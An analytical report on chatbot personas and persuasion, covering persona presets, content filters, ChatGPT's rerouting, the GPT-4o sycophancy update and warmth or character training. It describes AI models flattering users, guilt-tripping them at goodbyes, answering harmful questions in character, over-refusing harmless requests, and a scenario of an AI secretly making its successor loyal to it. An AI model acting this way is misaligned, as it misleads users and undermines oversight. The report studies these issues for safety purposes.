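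In principle, the instruction hierarchy makes presets fairly safe, because the provider's rules still rank above the user's choice. Someone could ask for a gossipy friend but couldn't turn off a rule against guilt-tripping. However, in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth increased attachment even without manipulative instructions. A rule against manipulation wouldn't prevent that, and the people most likely to become attached may also be the most likely to choose a devoted companion.

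Assigning a model a character can also weaken its safeguards. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models given a character were initially more likely to answer harmful questions than the same models without one. When asked about the most painful way to kill someone, Gemma 3 as Lestat described where to strike if there had been no earlier conversation, but refused after 102 rounds in character. Several of the eight characters were villains, so a preset called "friendly" would presumably do less harm, but a provider should still test each preset separately, starting with the first message.

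In the same experiment, characters held up better when the conversation was about them than when the user wanted help with a task. This suggests that a companion persona will last longer than a tutor's preset manner, because discussing the companion's feelings keeps bringing its character into the conversation, while answering questions about fractions does not.

### Telling a chatbot to have no personality

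A few lines in a system prompt can make a model act like a tyrant, and a provider could try to remove its character altogether in the same way, by instructing it to be neutral or to say that it has no personality. To test this, researchers could give two groups of people the same chatbot, include the instruction for only one group, and compare the chatbot's tone, its effect on people's opinions and their satisfaction. None of the persuasion experiments described so far made this comparison, but their results suggest what to expect.

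A system prompt would almost certainly change a chatbot's tone. In early 2023 ChatGPT often described itself as neutral and denied having beliefs or experiences, but it still had a recognisable character, rather like a polite clerk, with its own way of declining questions. With Grok, removing instructions seems to have worked better than adding them. The version xAI sells to businesses, which lacks the public bot's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the Times's questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. However, a chatbot that is neutral about politics can still be very charming.

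Instructing a chatbot to be neutral would probably change its tone more than its persuasiveness, because it can still supply the facts that worked best in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. It might even seem more credible, since people may not expect a neutral chatbot to argue for anything. To reduce its influence on opinions, the provider would need a separate instruction limiting what it argues for and how many claims it makes. A neutral tone is more likely to reduce the attachment that warm presets encourage.

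Users might not mind much, since participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found the cold versions less engaging but no less helpful. However, an instruction to be neutral might have a weaker effect than the activation steering used in that trial, or its effect might wear off.

Telling a model to deny that it has a personality carries an extra risk. A researcher who spoke to Understanding AI noted that some assistants learn in training to deny having preferences, although models do seem to have implicit ones. This mismatch creates a tension in the assistant character, which might make the model more likely to switch to a different character, such as an AI that claims to be conscious. This is speculation, but it fits the persona account because many fictional characters who say they have no feelings are robots, and quite a few of those stories end by revealing that the robot does have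 them.

A broad rule would also interfere with fiction. If the system prompt requires a neutral voice at all times, a novelist's request for a con man's patter conflicts with it, and a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will ignore the request. Better training on the hierarchy makes this worse, because the model then follows bad rules as reliably as good ones. The provider could add an exception for fiction, but then anyone who wants the patter for another purpose can claim to be writing a novel.

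Giving a model a character has drawbacks, so a plainer chatbot would be better at some jobs. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models playing a character followed general instructions less well than the same models without one. They were also more likely to refuse harmless requests, and these refusals became more common as the interview conversations went on. Gemma 3, playing a witch called Mary Sibley, helped with staging a massacre for a TV show at the start but refused the same request after 102 rounds.

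For tutoring, it matters whether the provider wants to enforce a rule or a way of teaching. One test that Guo and colleagues used puts the answer to a maths problem in the system prompt. The model may give only hints, and the user tries to get the answer out of it. GPT-5 Mini already passed 96 per cent of the time, and training on the hierarchy raised this to 99. A Socratic tutor also has to keep asking questions for a whole lesson, even when explaining would be easier. Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that such a tutor may gradually start explaining things directly. Even if every answer were correct, the student would miss the practice the lesson was meant to provide.

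## Content filters and rerouting

A system prompt can make a manipulative reply less likely, but it has no further effect once the model has written one. A content filter can still block that reply before the user sees it, which is why the proof by Wolf and colleagues doesn't cover filters. But the filter first has to recognise the reply as manipulative, and a guilt trip is harder to recognise than instructions for making a bomb.

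### From text to action

Suppose someone tells a companion bot that she has to go because her sister has arrived, and the model drafts the reply "She always gets you. When do I?" A filter deals with the draft in four steps:

1. It reads some text, which might be the draft alone, the draft and the user's message, or the whole conversation.
2. It calculates a score, usually an estimate of how likely the text is to break a rule.
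3. It compares the score with a threshold that the provider has chosen.
4. If the score is above the threshold, it takes an action, such as blocking the reply.

The first step matters because the same draft is harmless if the user is rehearsing a play. Anthropic's first filters to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons scored messages and replies separately. The company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a version that reads each reply together with the message that prompted it. This more than halved successful attacks by human testers but needed 50 per cent more computing power. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a more recent model, also read saved memories, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

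The simplest way to calculate a score is to look for words on a list. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word lists to find users who mistreated chatbots in real chat logs. When an AI judge checked a sample of the flagged messages, only about 40 per cent had been flagged correctly. A similar list for hedging in the chatbots' replies was right 18 per cent of the time, and it mostly picked out fiction. Providers therefore tend to use language models as filters. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, describes an open-weight filter that labels content safe or unsafe and gives the most likely type of violation. The provider then decides what to do.

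Lowering the threshold catches more bad replies but also flags more harmless ones. Some systems use two thresholds to save money. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a cheap classifier handles the clear cases and passes those that score between the two thresholds to a slower language model.

| Action | What happens to the guilt-tripping reply | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
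| Block | The user gets a standard refusal | A harmless request fails |
| Rewrite | A second model removes the guilt | The user gets altered text |
| Warn | The user sees the reply with a note | The user learns to ignore notes |
| Reroute | A different model writes a new reply | The chatbot's voice or ability changes |

### Why persuasion is hard to recognise

A filter for a forbidden topic can often judge a message by its content, because instructions for making a bomb are dangerous whoever reads them. Whether a persuasive message is harmful depends on the circumstances. "You don't need people like that in your life" could come from a manipulative companion, a novel, a practice session for trainee therapists or a sensible friend. A debating coach may even want the chatbot to argue as unfairly as possible, so that a student learns to cope with it.

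Some of the tactics catalogued by El-Sayed and colleagues can't be detected from a single message. Fearmongering can work by repeating a minor danger until it seems major, and a filter that checks one message at a time can't detect the repetition. Cherry-picking leaves facts out, so detecting it requires knowing which facts are missing. Promising a reward is deceptive if the reward never comes, which nobody can tell from the promise. El-Sayed and colleagues also warn that long interactions allow persuasion in "small and sometimes unnoticeable increments".

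Filters are more accurate when they have something definite to check. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested AI models in several settings and built automatic scoring for each. In the sales setting, a program labelled claims as accurate, misleading or false, and agreed with a person on all 30 replies in a sample. In a committee discussion about job candidates, another program judged which way the comments leaned. It agreed with a person only 76.9 per cent of the time, below the 85 per cent the researchers had required, so they dropped it. The sales sample is small, but the difference makes sense, because a program can compare a sales claim with the product's description, while a slanted discussion can consist entirely of fair comments.

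Tests of filters made specifically for manipulation have had mixed results. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that shows users which tactics a chatbot is using. The interface relied on the chatbot's own plan, which a real product wouldn't reveal. When the researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text instead, their classifier scored below 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This was only one attempt, and a purpose-built classifier might do better.

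*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a classifier that looked for dark patterns (design tricks that push people towards a choice) as people chatted with a bot. The bot was scheduled to be manipulative in some turns and neutral in others. In the two groups that saw the classifier's warnings, it disagreed with the schedule about five times per person on average. Some of these disagreements weren't errors, because the schedule wasn't a fully reliable guide to which turns were manipulative. Human coders found the planned manipulation in only 88 per cent of the turns that should have contained it, and found some manipulation in 2 per cent of the neutral turns.

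People agree much more closely when the situation is narrow. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. Two raters judged whether each reply was manipulative, and their agreement was at least 0.91 for every app, where 1 is perfect. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies were manipulative overall, with rates from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. A sixth, Flourish, had none. A filter for guilt-tripping at goodbyes therefore looks feasible, but it would miss manipulation in the rest of the conversation.

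### Reading more of the conversation

If the harm builds up over a conversation, the obvious remedy is to let the filter read more of it. Detecting scams is a similar problem, since a scammer may make small talk for days before mentioning money. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a system that keeps a running summary of the conversation and uses it to judge what comes next. On 278 test conversations, the system missed 2 of the 128 scams and raised false alarms on 4 of the 150 harmless conversations, all of them wrong-number exchanges.

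Scams are easier to filter than manipulation in one respect, because they usually lead to a request for money or personal details. A companion bot may make someone dependent without ever requesting anything.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI extended the idea across separate conversations using "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use later. In difficult internal tests spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries. OpenAI tested its own product on simulated dangerous conversations, so the size of the improvement in real use is uncertain.

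The summaries don't cover emotional reliance. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Detecting gradual dependence would require keeping notes on users' friendships and moods over weeks or months, including those of many users who are fine. Some users would reasonably find these notes more intrusive than a chatbot that flatters them.

### One correct flag in eight

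Even a good classifier flags mostly unaffected users when the problem is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier catches 95 per cent of these users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. About seven in eight of the users it flags would then be flagged wrongly.

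Out of a million users, 1,500 show the problem, and the classifier catches 1,425 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. The share of flags that are correct is

1,425 / (1,425 + 9,985) ≈ 12.5 per cent,

or one in eight. The table shows how this share changes with the false-alarm rate if the classifier still catches 95 per cent of real cases.

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags per million users | False flags per million users | Share of flags that are correct |
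|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,425 | 49,925 | 3% |
| 1% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,425 | 999 | 59% |
| 0.05% | 1,425 | 499 | 74% |

The problem is worse for individual messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.03 per cent of messages show signs of heightened attachment, so with the original error rates only about one flagged message in 36 would be a real case. With the scam detector's error rates and a prevalence of 0.15 per cent, only about one flag in 19 would be correct. The detector looks much better on its test set because nearly half of those conversations are scams.

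OpenAI's figures are uncertain too. The company says such conversations are hard to detect and measure, and that small differences in method can change the results a lot. The figures also count users who seem attached, not manipulative replies, so they don't measure how often a persuasive persona appears. Expert judgement doesn't fully resolve this uncertainty, because clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

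*Beyond Simulations* (2026) provides a real example from a mental-health chatbot. In a set of 600 sessions that clinicians had labelled, an AI judge flagged all six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It wrongly flagged only five of the other 594, a false-alarm rate of 0.8 per cent. Even so, just 6 of its 11 flags were correct. That was acceptable because clinicians reviewed the flags, and reading five extra conversations costs little compared with missing a suicidal user. (Six cases are too few to establish that the judge catches nearly everything.)

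A second check can remove many of the false flags. If another classifier with the same error rates examined the 11,410 flagged users and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would keep 1,354 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so around 93 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since both classifiers may well wrongly flag the same love scene.

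A provider can also use the filter only where the problem is common. If 37.4 per cent of a companion app's goodbye messages are manipulative, about 98 per cent of the messages flagged by a classifier with the original error rates would be manipulative. However, a provider whose app needed such a filter could instead stop training or instructing its bot to try to keep people from leaving.

### What the impossibility results assume

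Two theoretical papers argue that no filter can catch everything. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes filters that look for particular strings of text from filters that judge meaning. Its main result, which is about the second kind, assumes that the model can follow any instructions for rewriting its output reversibly, and that the user may know how to recover the original when the filter doesn't. Any harmless-looking text could then have a forbidden meaning for that user, so a filter that applied its rule consistently would have to block everything or nothing.

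Glukhov and colleagues also draw on a computer science theorem that no general procedure can determine what every possible program will do. A perfect filter for harmful programs is therefore impossible in theory. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and text, though checking programs remains hard in practice. They also acknowledge that current models may not follow instructions reliably enough to satisfy the paper's first assumption.

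*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts apart from innocent ones. Providers usually want a filter to be much cheaper to run than the model, because otherwise each reply would cost about twice as much. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that some puzzles are quick to set but take a long time to solve, even with a lot of computing power, so the model has enough time to solve a puzzle that the filter can't.

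The proof shows that such models exist, not that ChatGPT is one of them, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. The proof also applies only to filters without access to the model's internals. Anthropic's newer system starts with a probe, a small classifier that reads Claude's internal activations, so the proof doesn't directly cover that system.

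Another of their theorems, about filters that read the model's replies, is more relevant to persuasion. It holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The crucial assumption is that the harm depends on a standard neither the model nor the filter can consult. Something like this is true of a companion bot. Whether a month of affectionate messages has harmed someone depends on whether he has stopped seeing his friends, and he may never mention that in the chat.

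The other results mainly concern people who are trying to get harmful material past the filter. Someone whom a chatbot is slowly manipulating usually isn't hiding anything, so ordinary errors and low prevalence are more serious obstacles than cryptography. (The exception is a user who wants a possessive companion and will work to get one.)

A filter can also be useful without blocking every attack. Anthropic's first-generation filters reduced the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommend treating filtering as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring to limit the damage. They also describe an alternative, which is to let the model return only outputs from a pre-approved list. That would prevent manipulation if someone had checked the list carefully, but the chatbot could no longer compose new replies.

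### The price of a false alarm

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the effects of filters in commercial use. Its first generation of filters needed 23.7 per cent more computing power and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The next generation uses a lightweight probe to screen all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A false alarm from the probe therefore takes some extra computing time but doesn't lead to a refusal. This system needs about 1 per cent more computing power. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests.

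A filter can have a low error rate across all requests and still cause serious problems for a particular group of users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation of classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but 26 per cent of those in GPQA, a much harder set. Larger classifiers made fewer mistakes, so the researchers attribute much of the problem to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. A filter for manipulation might similarly have little effect on people who ask for recipes but wrongly block many of a crime novelist's requests.

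Anthropic deliberately made Claude Fable 5's filter too broad at launch, blocking almost all biology requests and sending them to a less capable model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on one set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 per cent when independent testers counted the filter's refusals as failures. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this cut the number of biology requests sent to the other model by about 85 per cent.

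Anthropic justified the broad filter by pointing out that a single misuse of biology could be catastrophic. The same argument is hard to make about persuasion, because one guilt-tripping reply is unlikely to ruin anyone's life. A filter broad enough to catch nearly all such replies would also block charity appeals, love letters and most dialogue written for fictional villains.

### ChatGPT's rerouting

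Rerouting can make false alarms less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering). It would do this whichever model the user had chosen. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

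Later that month, users noticed that their chats were changing models. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder pointed out that these topics covered much more than acute distress, and heise noted in *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* that it wasn't clear how sensitive a topic had to be. The system switched models temporarily, message by message, and ChatGPT told users which model was active only if they asked.

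Many of the complaints Nield describes in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* came from paying customers who wanted to keep using GPT-4o or another model they had picked. They couldn't turn the rerouting off and often couldn't tell when it had happened. One complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should be able to choose a model that suits their tolerance for risk.

The secrecy would have been fairly easy to fix. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when a filter on Fable 5 sends a request to another model, the user sees a notice and the reply carries the name of the model that wrote it. Users can choose to have the conversation pause instead. But a notice about distress is more personal than one about biology. If only one flag in eight is correct, most of the people who learn that ChatGPT flagged them as vulnerable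 will not be vulnerable.

Rerouting also changes the persona in the middle of a conversation. Someone who feels close to GPT-4o could suddenly get a more cautious reply just after confiding something painful, and might take it as a rejection. Conversely, if the second model reads the earlier conversation, it may partly imitate GPT-4o's affectionate replies, because they are evidence about which character is speaking. A provider could test this by giving the second model the same final message with and without the earlier replies.

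The published evidence doesn't show how much rerouting helped. OpenAI's October 2025 report gives large reductions in undesirable responses, but it attributes them to a GPT-5 update that involved retraining, and it gives no separate figure for rerouting. By then the company had also started rerouting conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had selected a model without reasoning (OpenAI, *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, 2025).

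In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its cheapest subscription. The router also sent difficult questions to reasoning models, which were expensive to run and could take minutes to answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a source who said this had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. The change also ended the rerouting of distressed users on those plans, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. OpenAI justified the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant, the new default for these users, scored better on safety benchmarks. If the default model handles distress as well as the model that used to take over, rerouting adds little, and most of the protection now has to come from how OpenAI trains the default model.

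## Retraining the default character

Retraining changes the model's parameters, so the new behaviour doesn't depend on a hidden instruction whose effect can fade or a filter that has to detect problems. Developers created the Assistant through this kind of training, and they keep adjusting it after release. But they train with examples and rewards, and a model can learn an unintended character from these. For example, after OpenAI retrained GPT-4o in April 2025, the model began flattering ChatGPT's users.

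### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained its procedure a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update goes through the same two stages as InstructGPT, training on example replies and then reinforcement learning. The second stage scores the model's replies with several reward signals, and OpenAI decides how much weight each one gets. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it.

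The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher training data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has a share w of the total weight, the honest reply leads by

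0.3 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w = 0.3 − 0.7w

The honest reply loses its lead when w reaches about 43 per cent. If w starts at 20 per cent and two separate changes each add 15 points, either change alone raises w to 35 per cent, where the honest reply still leads by 0.055. Both changes together raise w to 50 per cent, where the flattering reply leads by 0.05.

Training can turn these small leads into large differences in behaviour. In the ideal case, with a penalty of strength 0.01 for moving away from the starting model, either change alone would make the honest reply about 245 times more likely relative to the flattering one. Both changes together would make it about 148 times less likely, and a team that tested each change separately would miss this.

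The new model flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. That explanation fits the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warmth appealed most in early sessions.

OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the model's sycophancy. The automated tests of behaviour gave good results, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style. A small group of users liked the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. OpenAI launched the update based on these results and later called that the wrong decision.

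The A/B test was badly suited to catching flattery. It measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the product. The new reward signal came from the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please raters by flattering them would also do well on the test. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as models exploiting quirks in human evaluators instead of improving their answers.

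OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, but its account includes no figures for how well this worked. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let personality problems block a launch, even if the A/B results were good.

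### Retraining for distress and attachment

Six months later OpenAI reported on a deliberate attempt to change the default character. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians had helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating those the model wrote. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, and used them to train GPT-5 and measure the results. It released the retrained model on 3 October 2025.

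| Subject | Undesired replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Undesired replies as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated score, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% to 97% |

All three measures improved on all three subjects, which is fairly good evidence that the default character got better. The size of the improvement is less certain. If the new model gave undesired replies only 3 per cent of the time in difficult conversations about emotional reliance, and this was 42 per cent less often than GPT-4o, then GPT-4o's rate was only about 5 per cent. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI chose these conversations for being likely to go wrong. The clinicians probably applied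 a stricter standard than the automated grader, or judged harder conversations.

The automated scores probably also exaggerate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. A new model with just as many weaknesses, but in different places, would score better on such a test. The estimates from real use avoid this problem, but they rely on OpenAI's own definitions and detection methods. The figure for suicide and self-harm also reflects other safeguards the company introduced around the same time.

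Retraining had few visible side effects. Scores improved on most of OpenAI's other safety tests, including those for prompts designed to get around the rules, but fell slightly on extremism. On a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46 to 44 per cent and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49 to 52 per cent, changes the addendum doesn't explain.

The retrained character is still warm. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to real people. The model thanks the user, says it can add to human company but not replace it, and points out that real people can surprise and challenge them. It then asks what makes talking to it feel better, which invites the user to keep talking. Encouraging a lonely person to see friends is also an attempt to influence them, though most people would welcome it. OpenAI changed what the character encourages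 people to do, but there is no sign that this made the model worse at encouraging them.

### Training a character on purpose

Companies publish little about how they train a chatbot's character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first public version of the whole process and used it to give 11 personas to three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). One persona was loving, another was sycophantic, and a third sabotaged users with harmful advice while seeming helpful.

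The process has three stages:

1. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of about ten statements in the character's own voice. The humorous persona's includes a statement that it isn't afraid to tease people gently.
2. A larger model reads the constitution and answers prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts in its normal manner. Training then makes the small model favour the in-character answers over its own.
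3. The retrained model writes about itself and talks to a copy of itself. The researchers train it on 12,000 of these texts, which fill in details that the constitution left out.

The researchers then told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. Models that had only a system prompt to keep them in character often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Retraining preserved the personas most often on average across the three models. Activation steering did well on two of them but poorly on Qwen.

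The third stage helped the character recover after out-of-character text. The researchers had the original Llama answer a question as it normally would, then asked the retrained version to continue. A classifier that identified personas from the continuations scored 0.79 after the second stage alone and 0.95 after the third, where 1 is perfect. This is encouraging because a model's earlier replies normally pull later ones towards the same character. However, the test covered only a single follow-up reply, so it doesn't show whether the character would last through a month of conversations.

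Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training has little or no effect on general ability, except with the saboteur persona, whose constitution encouraged misleading answers. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 per cent with the loving persona. Llama's score barely changed and Gemma's rose slightly. The researchers also used the same AI model to write the in-character answers and to judge which replies were more coherent, so it may have favoured its own style.

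### Warmth costs accuracy

A larger experiment found the same problem in five models, which makes it less likely that Qwen's lower score was a quirk of one small model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations with people to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies, then compared each model with its original version.

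The test questions covered general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong between 4 and 35 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. The researchers also added remarks to the questions, for example that the user was feeling down or believed a wrong answer.

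| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 points |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 points |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

These averages are smaller than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract, but they are still large relative to the original error rates, which rose by about 60 per cent on average. The increases are also larger in the situations a companion bot is most likely to encounter. In the paper's example, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

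Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The researchers also trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on cold versions of the same replies, which were direct, brief and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning itself didn't cause the loss of accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, but warmth is the most likely cause.

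A system prompt can have a similar effect. The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that Qwen 32B and Llama 70B made more errors when instructed to be warm, without any retraining. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with retraining, but when users expressed wrong beliefs, the increase reached 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama. A user who picks a friendly preset may therefore get a less accurate chatbot without knowing it.

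This result is expected if models learn characters from human text. People who write warmly also tend to soften bad news and avoid contradicting each other, so examples of warmth are evidence for a character who does all of these things. But the link needn't be permanent. A good doctor can be kind and still tell a patient that a supplement won't cure cancer, and a developer could train a model on many replies like that. The experiment tested training that rewards warmth and does nothing extra to protect accuracy.

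Based on these results, training a model to be colder would probably reduce users' attachment to it without making it much less accurate. But a blunt, accurate chatbot could still change people's opinions with facts.

### Teaching a model to deny its feelings

A provider might also train its chatbot to say that it has no emotions or personality. There is a reasonable case for this, because users in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became more inclined to believe in AI consciousness after a month with versions of a chatbot that claimed to have feelings. Marks and colleagues predict that such training could backfire. They compare the Assistant to a warm, personable human who denies having any emotions. Most of us would suspect that this person was hiding them, and might conclude that they were dishonest in general. If a model generalizes in the same way from the Assistant's denials, the training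 would make the Assistant more deceptive.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that has to keep its system prompt secret. It could falsely say "I do not have a system prompt", or it could say that it can't disclose the prompt. Both replies protect the secret, but Marks and colleagues expect training on the false one to produce a character who is more willing to lie. They also warn against training a chatbot to be cheerful with abusive users, because the model might infer that the Assistant is secretly frustrated.

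Marks and colleagues report no experiment on any of this. The nearest evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow examples changed a model's whole character. But those examples contained bad code or bad advice, which is much clearer evidence of a bad character than a denial of emotions. Training text also includes many chatbots that say they have no feelings, and a model could easily learn that this is how an AI talks. If honest and dishonest AI characters deny having emotions equally often, a denial is no evidence of dishonesty and the training should do little harm.

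Whether the denial looks dishonest also depends on the rest of the character. A denial is more suspicious from a chatbot that jokes and says it missed the user than from one that gives information in a flat, impersonal tone. On this account, the riskiest choice would be to keep the charm and add a disclaimer, which is also the easiest way to make an existing product look safer.

Researchers could test the prediction by training three copies of a warm model. The first would learn to deny having emotions, the second to say that the question is unsettled, and the third to deny something that is plainly false, such as that it has a body. The researchers would then check how often each copy lied about unrelated matters, such as a secret in its system prompt. If the first copy lied more than the third, the prediction would be right. Repeating the test with a cold model would show whether the warmth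 matters.

For now, the wording that makes the weakest claim is probably safer. Marks and colleagues suggest a standard reply saying that it is unclear whether AI systems have emotions and that the developer trained the model to give this answer. They aren't confident about this reply either, because no human character talks that way, and they recommend first teaching the model why developers train AI systems to give it.

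### Better role models in the training text

Another way to change what the model infers is to give it better characters to draw on. Early in post-training, a model learns that the Assistant is an AI, and many of the AIs in its training text are villains. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such portrayals affect how the finished assistant behaves. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, changing only the training text about AI.

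The researchers trained one version of the model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the AI content removed. For the other two versions, they added millions of artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text. The AI characters in one set of documents behaved badly, while those in the other set faced similar temptations and behaved well.

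The researchers then gave each model thousands of invented situations, each with one good and one bad option, and asked what an AI assistant would do. In one situation, the AI could secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option before any post-training.

| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
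| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because a model trained without any content about AI has no examples of an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it. The improvement also carried over to new situations, so the model hadn't just memorised answers.

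The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the bad option half the time, so the model trained on ordinary text may have had only a slight tendency either way. The extra documents about bad AI made no difference in new situations. After post-training, the model trained on those documents behaved slightly better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model already represents it clearly.

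The benefit of good examples lasted through post-training. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Developers may not need to start from scratch, because adding the documents only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining gave a rate of 15.2 per cent after post-training, nearly as good as the 13.2 per cent from adding them throughout.

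Scores fell by 2 to 4 points on average across seven tests of ability. Tice and colleagues call this minimal, but some scores fell further. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the model that had good examples throughout pretraining scored 55 per cent instead of 66. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training runs, so they don't know how much of this was chance.

These results are only limited evidence about persuasive companions. The models were far smaller than commercial ones and only chose between two written options. The questions covered sycophancy and deception, but none tested how a model treats a lonely user over several weeks. The good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained the models on narrow bad data. Still, the method could be adapted cheaply, using stories in which an AI companion notices that someone has stopped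 seeing friends and tries to help.

### Changing what an example implies

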